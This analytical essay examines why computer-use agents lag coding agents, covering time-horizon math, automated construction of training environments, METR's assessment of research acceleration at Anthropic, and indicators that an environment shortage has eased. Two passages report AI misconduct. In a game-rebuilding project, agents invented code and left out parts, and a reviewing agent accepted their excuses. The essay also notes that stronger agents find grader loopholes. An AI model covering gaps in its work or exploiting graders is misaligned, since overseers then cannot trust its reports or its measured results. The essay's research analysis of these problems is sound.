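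Steel lists no *OSWorld 2.0* score for the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, which could all help with computer use but don't measure it. The latest comparable Claude result is therefore Fable 5.1's, and the latest from OpenAI's GPT-6 series is GPT-6.1 Sol's partial score of 70.5% on the offline subset.

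Agents have also become faster. In OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both times are shorter than the median human time, although agents still make mistakes that a person would have to find and correct.

### A rough estimate for 2026

Full completion on *OSWorld 2.0* can be converted into a horizon by the method METR used for the original OSWorld. Suppose every task takes the median human time of 96 minutes. The calculation gives:

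| Result | Fully completed | Horizon, slope 0.6 | Horizon, slope 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | 31.4% | 39 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | 44.3% | 74 minutes | 57 minutes |

If the slope is 0.6, the software horizon of 27 hours is about 20 to 40 times as long as Claude Opus 5's horizon on computer use. At 3.6 months per doubling, that ratio puts computer use 16 to 19 months behind software. A slope of 0.3 gives a ratio of about 30 to 100, which overlaps almost entirely with METR's range for 2025.

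The time horizon for computer use seems to be growing at close to the same pace as the one for software. If the computer-use horizon was about two minutes in March 2025 (100 minutes divided by 50), reaching 39 to 74 minutes by September 2026 took 4.3 to 5.2 doublings, or one every 3.5 to 4.2 months.

These figures are too uncertain to show that the gap has narrowed. They combine two computer-use benchmarks with very different tasks. The software horizon is also a few months newer than the Claude Opus 5 results, which makes the gap look slightly wider.

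The larger problem is that human time may be a poor guide to how difficult a task is for computer-use agents. Yuan and colleagues classified tasks as easy, medium or hard for agents based on the agents' average partial score. Of the tasks that take people less than 30 minutes, only 11% were easy for agents and 44% were hard. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed just 20–24% of the tasks shorter than 45 minutes, so neither reached 50% even on these shorter tasks. No agent in that comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes. A single time horizon describes these results poorly because agents fail some short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length.

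### Clicking, seeing and remembering

Inaccurate clicking was once a plausible reason for the lag. METR cites the OSWorld team's finding that 75% of the failures it examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents could read a page's underlying structure instead of locating buttons in an image.

Clicking has improved a lot since then. GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right spot on the crowded screens of professional software. An agent can often recover from a missed click because it sees the next screenshot and can try again. Without such corrections, an agent that missed 7% of its clicks would almost never finish a hundred-click task. Yuan and colleagues found that the agents they tested mostly handled individual actions well, so clicking probably explains little of the remaining gap.

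Perception is a broader problem than clicking in the right place. An agent may find every control and still not notice that a transition in a video starts too late or that a part in an engineering model has the wrong shape. Of the 108 tasks, 45 require the agent to judge layout or geometry precisely, and 30 involve editing images, video, audio or 3D objects. Only six have a screen that keeps changing while the agent decides what to do, so slow reactions can't account for most failures.

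Some of the hardest tasks also depend little on perception. In one, the agent processes purchase orders while new chat messages change the budget and the approved suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 handled the spreadsheet correctly but missed one person's approval, while GPT-5.5 overwrote a protected row. The necessary information was available as text, but the agents failed to track it or use it correctly.

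Long visual histories could make such lapses more likely. A coding agent can search its files again for a fact it has forgotten, but a computer-use agent may have to remember which of several hundred screenshots contained it. The lower completion rate on longer tasks fits this explanation, as does the expense claim described at the start, in which Claude Opus 4.7 gathered most of the evidence but then got some details wrong on the form.

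Other findings also count against memory as the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces, compared with 37% for Claude Opus 4.7, but did not complete more tasks. Its completion rate was 13% whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.7's rate rose from 4.6% with 150 steps to 13% with 300, but only to 13.9% with 500. Agents also spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from errors and repairing their work, so better checking might help even if screenshots remain hard to remember.

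Some of the apparent gap may come from comparing tidy coding tasks with messy office work. METR's software tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Many tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* deliberately include conflicting records, missing information or instructions that change partway through. A coding task with the same complications would also be harder. Researchers could separate the effect of messiness from the effect of using a screen by giving agents the same office task through the screen and through commands, with identical records and graders.

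### Developers' priorities and scarce environments

Coding may also be ahead because developers worked on it first. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to the early data for each of four measures of progress and checked how well the curves predicted later results. The measures were a general capabilities index, METR's time horizon, a mathematics index and the coding benchmark WeirdML.

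Progress had accelerated on three measures but not on WeirdML. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for older models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Epoch notes that developers had targeted programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers and reinforcement learning is easier to apply. Epoch suggests that WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, may be too unlike the usual training tasks to have benefited.

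None of the four measures focuses on computer use, so the study can't show whether progress there accelerated less. The WeirdML result suggests that progress doesn't accelerate on every coding test, and that it depends on whether developers train for that kind of task. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

Companies could also connect a model to each program through its programming interface instead of having it use the screen, and many did. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, complained that AI had been "bottlenecked" by people painstakingly building these connections. As long as the connections worked well enough, developers had less reason to invest in computer use. OpenAI promoted Astra as the world's best computer-use model, so at least one large developer now gives the skill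 a high priority.

Developers' priorities and the scarcity of environments are hard to separate as causes of the gap. Developers may have concentrated on coding because its environments were much easier to make. Once they had chosen coding, they had less reason to build replicas of office software. The small models described in the previous sections improved after training on generated environments, so more practice helps. However, some improved mainly by using commands more often, and those experiments don't show how much extra practice would help the strongest models.

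The similar growth rates also don't show whether a scarcity of training environments is holding computer use back. If scarcity were slowing computer use more each year, the gap with coding should have widened, and there is no clear sign that it has. But improvements in general reasoning could raise both time horizons at the same rate while a shortage of practice keeps computer use behind by a constant factor. A lasting weakness in perception would produce the same pattern.

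## How automated construction could change the pace of progress

Coding agents can now build replicas and tasks for a small fraction of what people charge. This could cause a one-time jump in what computer-use agents can do, speed up their improvement over the long term, or have no visible effect.

### Three possible outcomes

Automated construction would cause a one-time jump in the computer-use time horizon if developers have enough compute and the right training methods but lack environments. They would train on the new environments, the horizon would rise quickly, and growth would then return to its old rate. Suppose the computer-use horizon is 50 times shorter than the software horizon, which is within METR's range for 2025, and both double every four months. A jump that multiplied the computer-use horizon by four would equal two doublings, or eight months of ordinary progress. The computer-use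 horizon would still be 12.5 times shorter than the software horizon, and that ratio would then stay constant.

Faster growth would eventually close the gap. If the software horizon doubles every d_s months, it grows by 1/d_s doublings a month, and the computer-use horizon likewise grows by 1/d_c. The gap shrinks by the difference between these two rates. A gap of G amounts to log₂ G doublings, so the number of months until it closes is

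T = log₂(G) / (1/d_c − 1/d_s)

For G = 50, log₂ G is 5.64. If software keeps doubling every four months and computer use starts doubling every two months, T is 5.64 / (0.5 − 0.25), or about 23 months. If computer use doubles every three months instead, T is about 68 months.

| Computer-use doubling time | Time to close a gap of 50 | Time to close a gap of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 158 months | 121 months |
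| 3 months | 68 months | 52 months |
| 2 months | 23 months | 17 months |
| 1 month | 8 months | 6 months |

The time computer use takes to catch up depends much more on the growth rates than on the size of the gap. If the software horizon doubles every 3.6 months, as METR now estimates, catching up would take 102 months instead of 68. Software progress may also speed up, since agents can build coding environments too. If both horizons doubled every two months, computer use would still trail by a factor of 50, although the delay would fall from about 23 months to 11.

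Automation could also have a large effect without visibly speeding up progress. An agent learns nothing from tasks it always passes, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones to keep improving it at the same rate. If supply has kept up so far, the current pace of progress already depends on a growing supply of harder tasks, and automation may only prevent a slowdown.

Faster growth could be hard to notice at first. A three-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 16 in a year, and a four-month doubling time by eight. That twofold difference is about as large as the gap between the horizons implied by the two published results for Claude Opus 5.

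### The case for a large effect

Mechanize, which sells training environments, makes the most ambitious case. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare reinforcement learning in mid-2025 with language models before OpenAI's GPT-3. Developers trained those earlier models separately for each task, whereas GPT-3 learned from a huge and varied collection of text and could do many new tasks after seeing a few examples. Barnett and colleagues say that reinforcement learning still relied on a few narrow environments, so the skills models learned did not carry over to other settings. They expect training across thousands of varied environments to produce models that adapt quickly to unfamiliar tasks.

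Barnett and colleagues measure training by how long people would need to do the same tasks. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of non-stop work at five minutes each. They estimate that matching the compute leading developers use for pretraining, the initial training on text, would take about a thousand times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1's training on these problems. With the same number of attempts per problem, that means about 6,000 years of tasks. They treat 10,000 years as the right order of magnitude.

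Automated construction makes that quantity affordable. If a computer-use task takes a person ten minutes on average, 10,000 years of non-stop work is about 526 million tasks. These would cost $263 billion at $500 each, but $226 million at the $0.43 that Wang and colleagues paid. Variety would probably be the harder problem, since even CUA-Gym had to reject instructions that were too similar to earlier ones.

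Mechanize proposes "replication training", in which a model receives a detailed specification and a working program and has to write a new program that behaves identically. Existing software supplies both the tasks and the standard for grading them. This trains coding rather than computer use, but an agent that gets better at copying software should also get better at building replica applications for computer-use training. Barnett and colleagues concede that thorough tests are still hard to write and that exact copying is an unusual job. They also doubt that replication training alone would lead to the full automation of work.

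Evidence since then supports a weaker version of their argument. Training on a very large variety of live websites improved Bai and colleagues' agent by 17 points on sites it had never seen. But when small models trained on desktop programs, only about a fifth to a quarter of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar programs. Those experiments used at most 200 applications, far fewer than Mechanize has in mind, so they don't rule out broader generalisation at a larger scale.

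Another reason to expect a large effect is that better agents can build better environments, which then train better agents. Coding agents currently write the replica, the setup scripts and the grader, while computer-use agents mainly test the result. Computer-use agents can therefore improve with help from coding agents, which are more capable. As computer-use agents improve, they should also find more of the faults that spoil replicas.

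The gains from this loop could still shrink with each round. Suppose the first round of better environments raises an agent's score by ten points, and each later round adds half as much as the one before. The total gain would approach 20 points, a one-time improvement. Progress would speed up for longer only if later rounds added about as much as earlier ones, or more. The projects described in earlier sections don't show which is more likely, because they trained other, mostly smaller models instead of the agents that built the environments.

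### The case against a jump

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that better environments probably wouldn't cause a jump in AI progress. He was replying to people who expected one because they thought developers had spent heavily on reinforcement learning with poor environments. Greenblatt thought better environments had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. In his view, a steady trend is the sum of many hard-won advances, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it, and progress would slow without new ones. A forecaster who extends the trend and then adds extra progress from better environments is therefore counting their effect twice.

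Greenblatt also considered whether environments might be an exception. Developers might put much more effort into them, but only by taking it from other work that was nearly as useful. Models might start building environments by themselves, but they would first help people build mediocre ones, so the benefit would arrive gradually. He accepted that the loop between agents and environments could eventually speed up progress, though he didn't expect the effect to be very visible.

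Even a large one-off gain may save little time. Greenblatt estimated that getting four times as much out of the same training compute is equivalent to only about half a year of progress. He was writing about avoiding mistakes in training runs, but the same conversion from compute gains to time applies to better environments.

Commenting on a forecast on Redwood Research's blog, one reader asked why automated construction didn't play a bigger part in it. The reader saw automated construction as a plausible route to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, and doubted that models were many years away from building challenging environments, such as most of the software that lets a model play Pokémon. Another reader questioned whether any simulation could capture jobs that involve real people and last for weeks.

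Models may be able to take over most of the work of building training environments by 2027 or 2028. Greenblatt guessed that engineers need a few days to make a good new class of environment. He thought a model doing this mostly alone would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people at least 24 hours, which he expected around 2028. METR's latest estimate of this time horizon is 27 hours, but at 50% reliability. If the curve relating success to task length still has a slope of 0.6, the horizon at 80% is about a fifth as long, or 5.4 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it would reach 24 hours around the middle of 2027. Agents had already prepared 200 applications for *Gym-Anything* by April 2026, although they needed audits and reminders to do it properly.

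Greenblatt's doubts about a jump have held up better, at least for computer use. The computer-use horizon appears to have grown at about the same rate as the software horizon, with no obvious jump after the first large collections of generated environments appeared in the spring of 2026. But the measurements could easily miss a modest jump, and the leading developers don't disclose how many generated environments they use.

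### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Greenblatt also expected overall progress to stay fairly steady, but evidence from Anthropic suggests that was too cautious. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company for 11 weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

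METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main evidence is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's general capabilities index. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

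METR's rough guess is that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public and, according to METR, redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks among the missing material. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this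 conflict had reviewed the person's work.

The assessment is good evidence that AI can accelerate AI research as a whole. METR saw internal measures of reinforcement learning, but the redacted public version doesn't break the acceleration down by stage of training. Automated construction of environments could therefore account for much of the speed-up or almost none of it.

Faster progress on well-specified tasks may also not bring equally fast progress in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If Naam is right,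 training on many well-specified, automatically graded office tasks could raise benchmark scores much more than it increases the amount of office work agents can do.

### What remains when construction is fast

Building environments is only part of the work of improving an agent. If it takes up a share a of the work and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by a factor of

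1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Suppose construction takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times faster. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so it runs about 1.8 times as fast. Even if construction were instant, the project would run only twice as fast.

If the computer-use horizon grew faster by the same factor of 1.8, its doubling time would fall from four months to 2.2. A 50-fold gap would then close in about 28 months, provided progress on software tasks didn't speed up too. The 23-month case above requires a doubling time of two months. If construction is half the work, reaching that rate would require construction to take no time.

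The actual share of total cost that goes to creating tasks varies between developers. Training Wang and colleagues' smaller model cost roughly $108,000, and generating its tasks added only $4,700. The same number of human-written tasks at $500 each would have added about $5.4 million, making the whole project almost 50 times as expensive. A leading developer that spends $2,400 of compute on each task, as Mechanize estimates, would save only about a sixth of its total cost by replacing $500 tasks with nearly free ones. Automation therefore helps small research groups much more than it helps the companies with the strongest models.

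Construction accounts for only about 4% of Wang and colleagues' total cost, so making it cheaper would now save them little. Compute has become the main cost, and more environments will increase it because the agent has to make many attempts in each.

The formula assumes that developers can't make up for a shortage of compute with better environments. In practice they can to some extent, for example by picking tasks of the right difficulty so that fewer attempts go to waste. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a model that allows this kind of substitution between researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments:

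research output = √(labour × compute)

Ten times as much labour gives √10, or about 3.2, times as much output. Applying the same model to construction and compute would give a speed-up of 3.2 instead of 1.8. The right figure for environments may lie between the two, but nobody has measured how well construction and compute can replace each other.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic assessment, uses the model to estimate how much more labour it would take to double the pace of progress. Progress also comes from growth in training compute, so researchers would have to improve algorithms two to three times as fast to double the overall rate, which would take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because researchers find the easiest improvements first. A large speed-up in one kind of work can therefore produce a much smaller speed-up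 overall.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers the doubling strong evidence against the view that a lack of compute makes extra labour nearly useless. But he thinks compute could still become a bottleneck later.

Graders also limit the pace. A generator that makes ten times as many tasks also makes ten times as many faulty graders unless checking improves. Careful checking takes a lot of compute, as it did for Wang, Wu and colleagues. Stronger agents find loopholes that weaker ones missed, so a grader that was good enough for one model may need repairs before the next model is trained with it.

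Someone also has to judge which tasks are worth building. In the tests that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America reports that the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing an evaluation is similar to designing a training environment, since both need tasks, starting states and graders. But METR's researchers wanted evaluations useful in their own work, which are harder to design than another valid spreadsheet task. The test suggests that people still have to work out which important skills the existing tasks miss. It doesn't show that models are bad at writing training tasks, since generated tasks have improved several agents.

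METR (2026) found a similar weakness in an earlier test. In June, it gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task, and the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. An agent with these faults could build thousands of working environments that train the wrong skill. Developers can reduce this risk by using agents' failures to decide which environments to build, as Pandya and colleagues do when they group an agent's failed attempts by cause. This helps with failures on existing tasks, but it won't reveal kinds of work that those tasks don't cover.

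### Working round the screen

Developers will need fewer screen-based training environments if agents can do more of their work through commands or programming interfaces. An agent that sends an expense claim directly to the expense system doesn't use the on-screen form, so the developer doesn't have to copy the form's layout, menus and pop-ups.

The developer still has to provide the expense system's records, a way to reset them and a grader. The software also has to respond correctly, for example by rejecting a claim that exceeds the hotel limit. But this behaviour may be easier to copy from a programming interface than from a screen, because the interface's documentation usually describes the requests and replies. A coding agent that has only screenshots must guess much of the software's behaviour. Text replies also take less compute to process than a long series of screenshots.

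Some agents already work mostly through commands rather than the screen. The gains from *CUA-Universe* came almost entirely from commands, and Wang, Wu and colleagues' agent nearly stopped using the screen during training. Agents may therefore get much better at office work without getting much better at using a screen.

This won't work for every application. Some have no programming interface, and others make only some of their functions available through one. Agents also have to look at the result when they arrange a slide or edit a video, even if they make the changes with commands.

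Someone must also build and maintain the connection to each program. Coding agents can do part of this, as they did for *CUA-Universe*. Progress in coding therefore makes screen environments easier to build, and less necessary for software that agents can operate through commands. If agents come to do most office work through commands, they could remain far worse at using a screen than at coding, but this would matter mainly for software they can't operate any other way.

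## Signs that the bottleneck has eased

Environments are a bottleneck if an AI developer would gain more from another good environment than from spending the same money on compute or researchers. Only the developer can measure this directly, and the leading ones don't publish such comparisons. Outsiders have to use indirect indicators. Here are eight, with thresholds that are rough judgements:

| Indicator | Suggests the shortage has eased | Suggests it continues |
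|---|---|---|
| Human hours per accepted environment or task | Minutes, at an unchanged standard | Several hours |
| Machine-built tasks that pass an outside audit | As many as among human-written tasks | Far fewer |
| Time from a program's release to a usable environment | Days | Months |
| Score on unseen software as developers add environments | Levels off | Keeps rising |
| Gap between the computer-use and software horizons | Shrinks for several quarters | Stays constant or grows |
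| Gains in software that nobody copied | Close to the gains in copied software | Much smaller |
| Price per sound task | Falls | Holds or rises |
| Who makes ordinary replicas | AI developers, while vendors sell expert tasks | Vendors |

In the fourth row, continued improvement is a sign that the shortage persists. If every added environment still makes an agent better at using unfamiliar software, developers could use more environments.

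### Human hours and outside audits

Projects that generate environments usually report machine time instead of human time. *SoftwareGym* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used coding agents to write 182 desktop applications, such as mail programs and table editors. The average application in a sample of 20 took 237 minutes and cost about $71. A model operated each application with mouse and keyboard, and the coding agents repaired what failed. The share of test cases that passed rose from 54.9% in the first version to 91.5% in the third. In a separate comparison, agents that tried to repair the programs by reading only the source code made no progress.

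People still do much of the checking. For *OSWorld 2.0*, two annotators each complete every task from start to finish. At a median of 1.6 hours per attempt, that takes more than three hours of work per task, before any revisions. Test tasks deserve more care than training tasks, so this figure is higher than training tasks would need. Human hours can also fall because people check less, so without an audit, a drop in hours is weak evidence that the bottleneck has eased.

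*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent audit figures. The researchers generated 500 websites with 6,842 tasks, but only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. Automated checks and repairs, averaging 18 minutes per site, raised this to 94.8%. The figure was 92.9% when measured by an analysis program kept out of the repair process, and 91.7% in the researchers' own audit. The closeness of the three figures is reassuring, but all of them come from the researchers themselves.

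Counting defects would have been a poor substitute because the most common ones, such as placeholder text, often did little harm. Rarer faults that made tasks impossible, such as missing submit buttons, damaged training most.

A task can also be possible and still have a bad grader. *Veritas* (2026) examined the official graders of several established benchmarks, and the results are a useful baseline for machine-built tasks:

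- In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one.
- In the coding benchmark DeepSWE, 36 of 106 gave full marks to a correct patch with one piece removed.
- In MCP-Atlas, which uses a model as judge, 72 of 500 verdicts changed when the judge saw identical input again.

A machine-built collection in which 70% of the graders are sound might therefore match some respected benchmarks.

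An audit's result depends heavily on what counts as a fault. For Agents' Last Exam, a model produced 715 problem reports that cited real code. Only 158 survived a second model's attempt to refute them, and the final count includes only tasks with a fault that showed up when the grader ran.

Small audits are also imprecise. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a project on diagnosing agents' failures, checked 20 of its environments by hand and found that six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. This suggests that 30% of the environments are defective, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. Narrowing it to five percentage points either side would take a sample of about 320 environments.

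Auditors should also check how graders score real attempts. In *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, a person labelled 120 attempts without seeing the automatic verdicts. The task-specific graders' verdicts matched the person's labels 88.9% of the time and a model judge's matched 92.2% of the time, after weighting for how the sample was drawn. The difference is within the margin of error.

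### How quickly agents can copy a program

There is no public data series on how long it takes after a program's release to build a usable environment, but agents got much better at copying software in 2026. In October, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reported the closure of decomp.dev, a website for hobbyists who decompile games, or recreate their source code from the finished program. A moderately large game used to take several volunteers years. The site's administrator said AI had sped up the work so much that it had broken the community. Koebler also described AI-written clones of Adobe's creative programs and Microsoft Office that mostly work but are in a legal grey zone.

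These projects often had a head start. Franco (2026) points out in *Decompilation on Steroids* that many of the games already had five or six years of volunteer work behind them, and that the tools had matured. Most of the projects also had the original program to check against, so an agent can compile its code, compare the result with the original byte for byte, and keep trying until they match.

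Without correct answers to check against, progress can be deceptive. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes using agents to rebuild a first-person shooter. After a month, they had recreated about 80% of the game. The menu appeared and maps loaded, but much of the code was wrong. The agents had invented some of the logic and left out other parts, and a reviewing agent had accepted the excuses in their comments. Heumann then added an automatic comparison with the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, 83% of the functions now match exactly.

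That is roughly 34,000 times as many tokens as the average SoftwareGym application took. The SoftwareGym programs are much simpler and don't have to match an original, so the comparison mainly shows how much token use varies. The time needed ranges from a few hours for a simple imitation to several months for a faithful copy of a large program.

Training rarely requires an exact copy of a program, but the functions that the tasks use must behave correctly, which is harder to check when the original runs on someone else's server. Decompiling doesn't work for products like Salesforce, which an agent has to copy from the outside. It works on programs that a developer already has and could often run in a virtual machine anyway, though a rebuilt version could still avoid licence fees and make resets and grading easier.

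The Adobe clones are closer to that situation. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes ArtCraft, for which developer Brandon Thomas reportedly used Claude Opus 5.5 to recreate seven Adobe applications. Thomas says the work relied on public specifications and observation of the originals, without copying Adobe's code. Guadamuz cautions that this is unconfirmed and that it is unclear how much of the code Claude wrote.

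Copying is likely to get easier still. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the challenges on the first attempt in SRE-Bench, a test of analysing finished programs. According to *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9%. Researchers have also begun to train agents in this skill directly. *ProgramGym* (2026) provides 1,648 environments in which a coding agent must explore a program and then reproduce it.

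### Shared tools and developers' statements

Shared tools reduce the work of connecting an environment to a training system. The open-source project OpenEnv gives every environment the same basic commands: reset() starts an attempt, step() submits an action and state() returns the current state. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026), written by the project's maintainers, explains that whoever builds an environment still has to create the application's behaviour and the scoring.

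Scoring can easily go wrong, as an example from the maintainers shows. In a project that trained a model to paint with code, a timeout or an unavailable grader produced a score of zero, so technical failures counted as bad paintings. A maintainer changed the system to return no score in those cases and leave those attempts out of the group.

In Calendar Gym, an environment built by Turing, agents completed about 90% of tasks that named the exact calendar identifiers, but only about 40% when the same tasks described the calendars in ordinary language. The number of environments in a shared library is therefore a poor measure of how much an agent can learn from them.

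NVIDIA (2026) offers a similar set of tools. NeMo Gym connects the agent, the application, its records and the grader, and NeMo RL runs the training. In a November tutorial, NVIDIA trained a model to file requests in a simulated support desk. Its success rate on 20 test tasks rose from 50% to 85%. In one test task, before training, the model found the right customer but saved the request as normal priority instead of urgent. The test tasks were new, but they came from the same application, so the result doesn't show progress on unfamiliar software.

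Developers' statements from late 2026 don't suggest that the shortage is over. Jin and colleagues still call building diverse and reliable environments a central bottleneck. NVIDIA instead says the difficulty is in choosing what to train on, defining success and checking whether training helped. The OpenEnv maintainers likewise hope that a common interface will leave developers more time to define tasks. All three are presenting their own tools, so they have a reason to stress the problems those tools address.

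### Whether more environments still help

The cleanest test would be to train the same model on 50, 100, 200 and 400 environments, with the same number of attempts each time, and then evaluate it on software that none of the environments imitates. In *Gym-Anything*, scores were still rising at 200 applications, but the test used software from the full training set.

*EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns for agents that use software through commands. Going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, but the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first. Even if every doubling helped equally, the second step would bring only about 31% of the first gain (log₂(85/75) / log₂(75/50) = 0.18 / 0.58), so a smaller second gain doesn't prove that the benefit of each doubling has fallen.

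A curve can also look flat because the environments are broken. Zhang and colleagues trained a very small model in their generated websites and tested it on WebShop, an existing simulated shop:

| Training | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded attempts | 30.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, unrepaired sites | 29.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, repaired sites | 37.2% |
| The same, with rewards for partial progress | 43.8% |

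Someone who had seen only the first two rows might have concluded that practice in environments no longer helped.

The content of the environments also matters. *EnvHarness* (2026) compared equal numbers of coding environments and found that those aimed at the limits of the agent's abilities helped it more than ordinary or generated ones. More complete environments aren't always better. In *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) stripped a set of phone applications of features the tasks didn't need. The trained agent's success rate in the full applications rose from 51.6% to 56.1%.

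Counts of environments should also separate those with screens from those without. *CompoWorld* (2026) used coding agents to turn tool descriptions into 448 services with 10,130 commands, and training on them raised a model's average score on eight benchmarks by 9.2 points. Services without screens may help with office work, but a large number of them doesn't show that environments with screens have become plentiful.

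### Progress on software that nobody copied

A benchmark score can jump because developers trained on copies of the benchmark's own applications. Jin and colleagues measured this effect by training one model in three ways. They counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded:

| Training software | OSWorld | SoftwareGym's test applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4% | 25.8% |
| OSWorld's applications | 61.5% | 33.3% |
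| Generated applications | 57.0% | 40.0% |
| Both | 58.6% | 47.5% |

Training on OSWorld's applications raised scores by 20.1 points on OSWorld but by only 7.5 points on the generated applications, so testing only on OSWorld would have overstated the improvement.

Training on the generated applications raised scores on OSWorld, which uses real software, by 15.6 points, or 78% of the gain from training on OSWorld's own programs. This is more encouraging than the weak transfer in earlier experiments, although many of the generated programs belonged to the same categories as OSWorld's.

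The choice of software can greatly affect how models compare. GPT-5.4 scored 73.8% on OSWorld and 74.2% on the generated applications. EvoCUA-32B, an open model specialised in computer use, was fairly close on OSWorld at 67.6% but scored only 35.0% on the generated applications. Training on OSWorld-like software could explain the drop, but so could weaker general reasoning.

A good test would include programs released after the model's training ended, or private ones that vendors haven't seen. New programs soon become training material, so the test regularly needs fresh ones.

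Changes in the gap between the time horizons are harder to detect over short periods. Suppose the computer-use horizon starts doubling every two months while the software horizon doubles every 3.6 months. In one quarter, the computer-use horizon would double 1.5 times and the software horizon 0.83 times, so the gap would shrink by a factor of about 1.6. The two published results for Claude Opus 5 differ by more than that if the slope is 0.6. After two quarters, the gap would have shrunk by a factor of 2.5, which would be easier to detect. The gap has not clearly narrowed so far.

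### Prices and vendors

Falling prices suggest that supply has eased only if quality has not fallen too. Prices can also fall because demand has moved to environments without screens, or because a large buyer has pushed vendors to accept less. No public record of contract prices exists after early 2026, so current prices are unknown.

If vendors move from replicas to tasks that need a doctor's or an accountant's judgement, ordinary replicas have probably become too cheap to be a good business. AI developers that build their own replicas may have automated the work, but they may also want secrecy or be unhappy with what vendors deliver. According to Dina, people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta invested in Bespoke Labs, but this doesn't show whether those companies lack replicas, expert tasks or something else.

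### A quarter in which the indicators disagree

Suppose the following figures came in for one quarter. All of them are invented.

| Indicator | Previous quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Price per task | $500 | $250 |
| Tasks delivered | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Tasks passing an outside audit | 90% | 60% |
| Score on a well-known benchmark | 75% | 85% |
| Score on 1,000 tasks in unfamiliar software | 40% | 42% |
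| Computer-use horizon | 60 minutes | 100 minutes |
| Software horizon | 27 hours | 48 hours |

The shortage has eased less than the price, the number of tasks and the benchmark suggest. The number of sound tasks only doubled, from 900 to 1,800, while the number of faulty ones rose from 100 to 1,200. The price per sound task fell by a quarter, from $556 ($500 / 0.9) to $417 ($250 / 0.6).

For a large developer, the total cost of a sound task may even have risen. If the developer spends $2,400 of compute on each task and doesn't screen out the faulty ones, the cost has gone from (500 + 2,400) / 0.9 = $3,222 to (250 + 2,400) / 0.6 = $4,417. For a university group that spends $100 of compute per task, the cost would have fallen from $667 to $583.

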